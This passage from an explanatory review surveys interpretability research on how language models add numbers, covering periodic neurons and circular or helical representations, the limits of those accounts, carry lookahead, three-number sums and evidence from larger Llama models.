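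Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons form separate clusters, each computing the sum for one period, and the model uses them for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron has a simple periodic pattern like those Nikankin and colleagues catalogued, and each cluster writes a position on one of the circles. This is the best evidence that the two accounts describe one mechanism at different levels. One rule (add the angles) covers every cluster, so the mechanism can also be described more briefly than by listing its neurons.

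The circles still don't fully explain the model's answers. Editing them moved the answers to chosen months, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles to about ten times their natural size. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, November 2026) reported the more serious problem that Llama-3.1-8B answered only 36.3% of month questions correctly when the sums ran up to 96. Training it to bring its circles for the two inputs closer to the ideal shape, without ever scoring its answers, raised accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on the correct answers.

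This improvement is not strong evidence for the circles, because the sharper circles alone do not explain it. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no more than when they copied a random set of directions. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards the ideal circles had therefore changed something else that the model needed, which the helix account does not identify.

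### What the addition studies leave unexplained

The explanations of how models add are incomplete, even in the models where they work best. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves and kept about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs. The helix also did worse than a generic nine-component summary of the activations on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. In the heuristic account, 9% of the important neurons match no known rule. The other matches can be loose, because a neuron counts as matching a rule if 60% of its strongest responses fit it.

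Both accounts mostly concern sums that a model can read and answer in single tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps the same restriction, to avoid mixing arithmetic with the problem of writing a number in pieces. A model that writes its answer digit by digit from the left needs to anticipate carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, looking one digit ahead gives 4 + 5 = 9, which doesn't show that the carry from 7 + 5 will change the hundreds digit from 3 to 4. This method works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are several to add.

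Sums of three numbers are less well understood, even when each number is one token. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) starts from a known circuit for these sums in Llama-3-8B, but had to work out the roles of ten components by hand because the original account did not give any. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

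There is less evidence from larger models. The 2026 experiments on months and on three-number sums all used Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main tests on Llama3-70B and found much the same organisation. A small share of neurons was enough to produce correct answers, and accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons matched to a problem. If the larger model used a single procedure instead of the rules, removing a few dozen neurons chosen for one problem should have damaged unrelated problems just as badly. It would be worth testing this directly. All these experiments trace a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its working can spread a long sum or a long chain of shuffles over many passes, and may then use a different procedure from the one it uses to answer at once.
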